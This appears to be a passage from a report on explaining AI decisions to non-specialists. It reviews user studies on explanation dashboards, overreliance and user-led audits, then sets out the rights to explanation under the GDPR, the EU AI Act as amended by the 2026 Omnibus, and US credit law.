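People without training can operate a carefully designed explanation dashboard. Abarca and colleagues had ten novices and ten experts use DashAI, the menu-based tool for building and explaining models, in sessions of about an hour. All 20 opened the explanation page and produced and analysed a permutation importance chart. Eighteen managed a partial dependence plot, 16 managed a SHAP chart for a single case, and 18 compared all three.

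The typical participant strongly agreed that the explanations were useful and accurate. Novices tended to be more positive than experts, who wanted more detail, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.082). Seeing the three explanations together rather than one at a time made no significant difference to people's satisfaction.

The DashAI study shows that the menus work, which matters for a tool whose users cannot write code. Abarca and colleagues also conclude that explanations improved people's confidence and their sense that they could predict the system, but the study cannot show an improvement because nobody used DashAI without explanations. The high ratings for accuracy don't show that the explanations were accurate, since novices could not check them.

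People may not want explanations at all outside a study. Lingqing Wang and others tested how 87 people responded to AI explanations in everyday situations, according to AI-ALOE, a US research institute for adult learning. Wang presented the study in 2025 at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. Participants did not readily accept the explanations. They cared most about being able to understand an explanation, and explanations of why the system gave one result instead of another (contrastive explanations) often had negative effects.

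This is awkward for designers because researchers commonly recommend contrastive explanations, which include counterfactuals, as the natural way for people to explain things to each other. Other studies support the complaint. Participants in the UK study found counterfactuals harder to understand than the two charts and less detailed than any of the other explanations. Cau and Spano also found that loan decision-makers rated counterfactuals as less understandable, even though no other explanations in their experiment showed any sign of improving decisions.

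People's preferences are a weak guide to what will help them. They may not even know what influenced them. In Cau and Spano's experiment, people said they gave the most weight to the applicant's details, then to the explanation, and the least to the AI's prediction, confidence and past accuracy. Yet the AI's confidence had the clearest effect on whether they agreed with the AI.

### Designs that make people think

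One response is to stop people from accepting advice too quickly. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested what they called cognitive forcing, which means designing the screen so that people have to engage with the problem. They asked 199 people to make decisions about nutrition with an AI's help and tried three versions:

- people made their own decision before the AI's suggestion appeared;
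- the suggestion appeared only if people asked for it;
- people had to wait for the suggestion.

All three designs aim to prevent anchoring, in which the first answer people see becomes the starting point for their own thinking. Compared with ordinary explanations, these designs significantly reduced overreliance, though they did not eliminate it. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The benefit was also greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. These designs could therefore widen the gap between users who already think carefully and users who don't.

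Later work is less encouraging about having people decide before they see the AI's advice. Cau and Spano cite several studies warning that people who decide first and then revise may improve only because they agree with the AI more, including when it is wrong. In the Delft trial everyone decided first, and people with explanations still gave up most of their right answers when the AI disagreed, so writing down an answer evidently doesn't make people defend it. The trial had no group that saw the AI's advice straight away, so overreliance might have been worse without the delay.

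The importance of need for cognition is also unclear. Cau and Spano found no significant difference in accuracy or mental effort between people with high and low need for cognition. But their participants saw the AI's advice immediately, so this result does not contradict the finding about cognitive forcing.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people who ignore an explanation are often making a sensible choice, because reading it takes effort and accepting the AI's answer takes none. If so, people should check the AI's answer more when checking becomes easier or a right answer becomes more valuable.

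In five experiments, 731 people tried to find the exit of a maze with an AI's help. The difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the size of the reward all affected how much people over-relied on the AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze alone. A maze suits this approach because anyone can follow a line drawn through it and see whether it crosses a wall. A loan decision offers no such simple check, and adding more charts to a dashboard would only give people more to check.

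### Evidence without a recommendation

Miller (2023) proposes a larger change, which he calls evaluative AI. Most systems recommend an answer and then justify it. Miller would have the system provide evidence for and against the options the person is considering, without recommending one.

Suppose a loan officer is inclined to refuse an application because the applicant changed jobs last month. An ordinary dashboard might recommend refusal and list the reasons. An evaluative one would show the evidence for and against the officer's idea. The records might show that people who had recently changed jobs missed slightly more payments, except for those who moved to a higher salary. The officer would still have to decide, but would not be anchored by a recommendation.

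The Delft trial drew on this idea for the chat that used people's own reasons. If someone named income as a main factor, for instance, the chat might show how income figured in the SHAP explanation or suggest exploring its effect. This version did not significantly increase trust or appropriate reliance compared with the ordinary chat with menus.

That is only weak evidence against Miller's proposal, because the chat still gave the AI's recommendation. The two-sided explanations in the exam experiment had the same limitation, because they also came with an answer. A proper test would compare people who see a recommendation with people who see only the evidence. It would also need to measure how long each group takes, because people have more work to do without an answer.

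### Letting people run the tests

Another option is to let non-specialists test the system themselves. The simplest tool lets them change one input and see whether the result changes, as the Delft dashboard and TalkTuner did.

People can also test a system without an official tool, by changing the inputs themselves. In 2020, Twitter users noticed that when a tall picture contained a Black face and a white face, the site's automatic preview often showed only the white one. They posted pairs of faces, swapped the positions and compared the results. Twitter had looked for racial and gender bias before releasing the feature and had found none.

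Twitter's researchers then ran a systematic test and reported in 2021 that the system departed from equal treatment by 4% in favour of white people and by 8% in favour of women. Users were right that the system was biased, but the most widely shared examples exaggerated the bias because people are more likely to share a striking result than a dull one. Users had identified the problem, and the company could measure how often it occurred. Twitter later stopped cropping most pictures automatically.

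Lam and colleagues tried to combine these strengths in *End-User Audits* (2022). Their tool, IndieLabel, helps people without technical training to examine a model that scores online comments for toxicity. It works roughly like this:

1. The user rates a small number of comments.
2. The tool estimates how that person would rate thousands of others, based on the ratings of people with similar views.
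3. It shows the topics on which the person's estimated ratings differ most from the model's scores.
4. The user looks at examples, decides whether there is a real problem, and writes a report.

Seventeen people tried it and found problems that formal audits had already identified. They also raised some that had received little attention, such as the model missing veiled hate that reinforces stigma and wrongly flagging slurs that marginalised communities had reclaimed. An engineer who has never heard a slur used affectionately would have little reason to test for the second error.

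IndieLabel's estimate of a user's opinions can be wrong, and when a user disagrees with a model, the model is not always mistaken. The tool also needs the individual ratings behind the training data, which companies rarely publish. A study of seventeen people can show that lay auditors sometimes find things experts overlook, but not how often.

### How the designs compare

The studies used different tasks and measures, so the table below is not a ranking. A design tested on maze tasks may not work for loan decisions. Most rows are based on only one or two experiments.

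| Design | What it helps with | What it costs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple chart of the main factors | Seeing what the model relies on | People read in effects that the chart does not show, often confidently | Good for comprehension: 200 people, mostly non-technical |
| Counterfactual | Seeing a change that would alter the result | People find it harder to understand and assume it names the most important factors | Mixed: possible gains in decisions, but poor ratings |
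| Sliders for adjusting counterfactuals | Exploring more cases | More frustration and mental effort, with no measured gain in understanding | One trial of 64 technical students |
| Chat with menus | Finding one explanation at a time | About 18 minutes more than a dashboard, with no clear advantage | One trial of 306 people across five formats |
| Chat with a language model | Asking questions freely | About 28 minutes more than a dashboard, and more right answers abandoned | The same trial, in a group added later |
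| Deciding first, waiting, or asking for advice | Reducing overreliance | People dislike it, and it may help reflective people more | One direct test with 199 people; doubts from later work about deciding first |
| Explanation that is quick to check | Catching wrong answers | Little effort for the user, but many predictions cannot be checked | Five experiments with 731 people, all on mazes |
| Evidence for and against, with no recommendation | Keeping the decision with the person | More work for the user | Little: a partial version brought no gain in the Delft trial |
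| Tests and audits by users | Finding problems that developers did not look for | Time, organisation and access to the system or its data | Clear examples, but only 17 people in the IndieLabel study |

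## What explanation does the law entitle people to?

The organisation that runs an AI system usually decides what its dashboard shows, but for some decisions the law requires it to give reasons. In the EU, the main rules are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data, and the AI Act. In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act applies to lenders. These requirements cover decisions with serious consequences, such as refusing a loan. They do not entitle a chatbot user to an explanation of an ordinary answer, such as a recommendation of one phone over another.

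### The right in the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, or if the person has explicitly agreed. The company must then let the person put their case, contest the decision and have a human intervene. EU or national law can also authorise such decisions, with its own safeguards.

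Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask an organisation for the data it holds about them. If the organisation makes decisions that Article 22 covers, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The GDPR mentions a right to an explanation only in its preamble, so it was unclear whether people had one. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

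### A good score and a refusal

The case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her automatically and judged that she was not creditworthy. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic behind the assessment. The agency challenged the order, claiming that a trade secret exempted it from telling her more.

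The agency had already given CK a score and told her that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". But that score showed that her credit was very good, so it could not be the reason for the refusal. In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the agency had not explained enough. The agency told her nothing more, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had met its obligation.

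CK went to court again. An expert whom the court appointed listed what the agency should disclose:

- the data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the formula;
- the value it gave her for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data received the same value;
- scores calculated in the same way over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the rest.

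The CJEU did not adopt this list. It held that people have a "genuine right to an explanation", and that the agency must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data. In effect, the word "actually" makes faithfulness a legal requirement, so the agency has to explain the assessment that led to the refusal, not the favourable score it sent her.

The organisation must explain the decision concisely and in plain language, however complicated its system is, and the person must be able to tell which of their data the organisation used. A complex formula alone does not meet this requirement, and neither does a detailed description of every step, because most people could not understand either.

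The CJEU added that a national court could accept an account of how far different data would have changed the result. A bank could produce such an account with a counterfactual search. But the Court referred to the personal data "taken into account", so a bank that mentioned only income, when a different postcode would also have secured the loan, might not satisfy a court.

An organisation that says the information contains a trade secret or other people's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. A judge could therefore compare CK's score with other people's even if CK never saw theirs. An Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, and the Court ruled that this conflicts with the GDPR.

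### The right in the AI Act

The word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR leaves a gap, because a bank can argue that the right does not apply if a loan officer made the final decision. In 2023 the CJEU narrowed this gap in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, ruling that a score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Article 86 of the AI Act narrows the gap further.

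According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the right to an explanation applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system, even if a person makes the final choice. The system must be for a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit assessment, employment or education. Critical infrastructure is also listed, but Article 86 excludes it. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

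The person can then ask the organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. They cannot use Article 86 where other EU law already gives them this right, so a fully automated refusal would normally fall under the GDPR. An article published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that this exclusion and the restriction to high-risk systems may limit the right's practical effect.

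Other parts of the Act are meant to help the staff who use a high-risk system:

- Article 13 requires the provider to make the output interpretable. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy and limitations and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets human overseers understand the system's limits, stay alert to overreliance, and overrule or stop it.
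- Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also tell people when it uses a system of this kind to make or assist decisions about them.

In several experiments, explanations made people accept wrong advice more often. A bank that tried to meet Article 14 by giving loan officers a chart of SHAP values could therefore weaken the oversight the article requires.

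### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The AI Omnibus, a law amending the EU's AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the Act's rules on classifying high-risk systems, the requirements for those systems, and the duties of the organisations that provide and use them. The postponed provisions, which include Articles 13, 14 and 26, now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

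Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the Omnibus did not postpone, so it formally took effect on 2 August 2026. It is much less clear whether anyone can use it yet, because the right covers only high-risk systems and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk does not apply until December 2027. An applicant could argue in response that Article 86 refers to the list in Annex III, which already includes credit assessment.

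The amended Article 111 makes that argument harder to make, because it applies the Act to high-risk systems already in use before the new deadline only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this exempts every credit model now in use from Article 86 until at least December 2027, and for longer if its design does not change significantly. Until a court decides otherwise, an applicant refused credit would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone.

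The exemption also covers later copies of the same system. A company that sells a credit-scoring system to one bank in 2027 could sell the same design to another in 2029 without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

The Omnibus justifies the delay on the grounds that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. In EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), nine civil society groups respond that the EU should have provided guidance and resources instead. They warn that companies now have a reason to bring systems to market before the deadline, and that the European Commission is also reopening the GDPR.

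### Credit refusals in the US

A US lender that refuses an application must either give its reasons or tell the applicant of their right to request them (Federal Reserve Board, 2011). The lender generally has 30 days to send this notice, called an adverse action notice. Unlike the GDPR right, this duty applies whether a person or a model made the decision.

Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the reasons to be specific and to include the principal ones. A lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or reach the qualifying score. In its official commentary, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. A lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is acceptable as a reason.

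The commentary also lets lenders choose between methods of selecting the reasons. They can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just passed. The two methods can give different answers:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, all applicants | Average, those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 10 | 14 | 12 |
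| Years in current job | 12 | 15 | 16 |

In this invented example, the applicant's largest shortfall is in income (4 points) when compared with all applicants, but in years in their job (4 points) when compared with those who just passed. A notice that gives only one reason could truthfully give either.

The CFPB addressed complex models in two circulars. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) states that lenders must give specific reasons even if their model is too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. *Circular 2023-03* (2023) warns lenders not to tick the nearest reason on the regulator's sample form if it is not the real one. For example, if a lender cut someone's credit because of what they had bought, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

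The CFPB withdrew the first circular in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, and its website now marks the second as archived. But the duty to give reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, which the circulars only interpreted. A lender that cannot identify the reasons for its model's decisions still cannot give the specific reasons the regulation requires, though how strictly the CFPB will enforce this requirement is now less clear.

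### One refused loan under each law

The applicant in the earlier SHAP example scored 0.35 and needed 0.50. Their postcode lowered the score and their income raised it. Suppose the bank wants to send a ranked list: "1. Postcode. 2. Income."

| Law | What the bank might have to tell the applicant | Would the ranked list be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, if the decision was fully automated | "We used your postcode and income. With the same income, you would have got the loan at some other addresses." | Doubtful: it names the data but not how they led to the refusal |
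| AI Act, Article 86, if a loan officer decided | "A model scored you below our minimum, mainly because of your postcode. A loan officer relied on that score." | No: it leaves out the role of the AI system |
| US credit law | "Principal reason: place of residence." | Not as it stands: income is not a reason for refusal, because it helped |

CK's case suggests that a ranking alone would not satisfy the GDPR. The Austrian court found that "equal weighting", which is in effect a ranking with every factor tied, did not explain her score.

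The list would reveal direct discrimination if it named a protected attribute. If Dun & Bradstreet had given CK the data on the expert's list, she would have learned whether the company had used her sex. A proxy such as a postcode would be easier to miss, and none of these rights entitles an applicant to a comparison between groups.

The AI Act gives that job to others. Under Article 77, public bodies that enforce equality law can obtain documents about a system through the authority that supervises it, though few documents may exist until the duties to produce them apply. The Omnibus also lets companies process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. EDRi and its partners fear that this will make such processing routine.

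### Real challenges or paperwork

Supporters of these rights argue that people cannot challenge a decision without knowing the reasons for it. In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC proposes that companies explain significant decisions without waiting for a request. A company that refuses to explain one would have to give its reasons by a short deadline. The consumer could then take the explanation to a supervisory authority and complain. The CFPB similarly argued that credit notices can help people correct a lender's mistakes or improve their chances next time.

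The opposing worry is that companies will produce explanations that satisfy officials but are not true. This happened in CK's case, when the Vienna authorities accepted an explanation that did not match the refusal. The CFPB warned of the same risk with sample forms. Even an honest lender can choose the explanation method that gives the least embarrassing reason. BEUC itself fears that, without clear guidelines, Article 86 could become "a purely formal obligation".

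CK's experience supports both views. Her right to an explanation let her force the agency to account for the contradiction between her score and the refusal. But few people would persist as long as she did over a contract costing €10 a month. The CJEU ruled more than five years after the Austrian court had first found in her favour, and the case then had to return to Vienna.

Much of the difficulty was that CK could not check the agency's account herself. A regulator with access to a company's model could check such accounts without making the model public. For a sample of refusals, it could change the factor that each notice gives as the main reason and run the model again. If the score stayed the same, the company would find it hard to defend the reason it gave.
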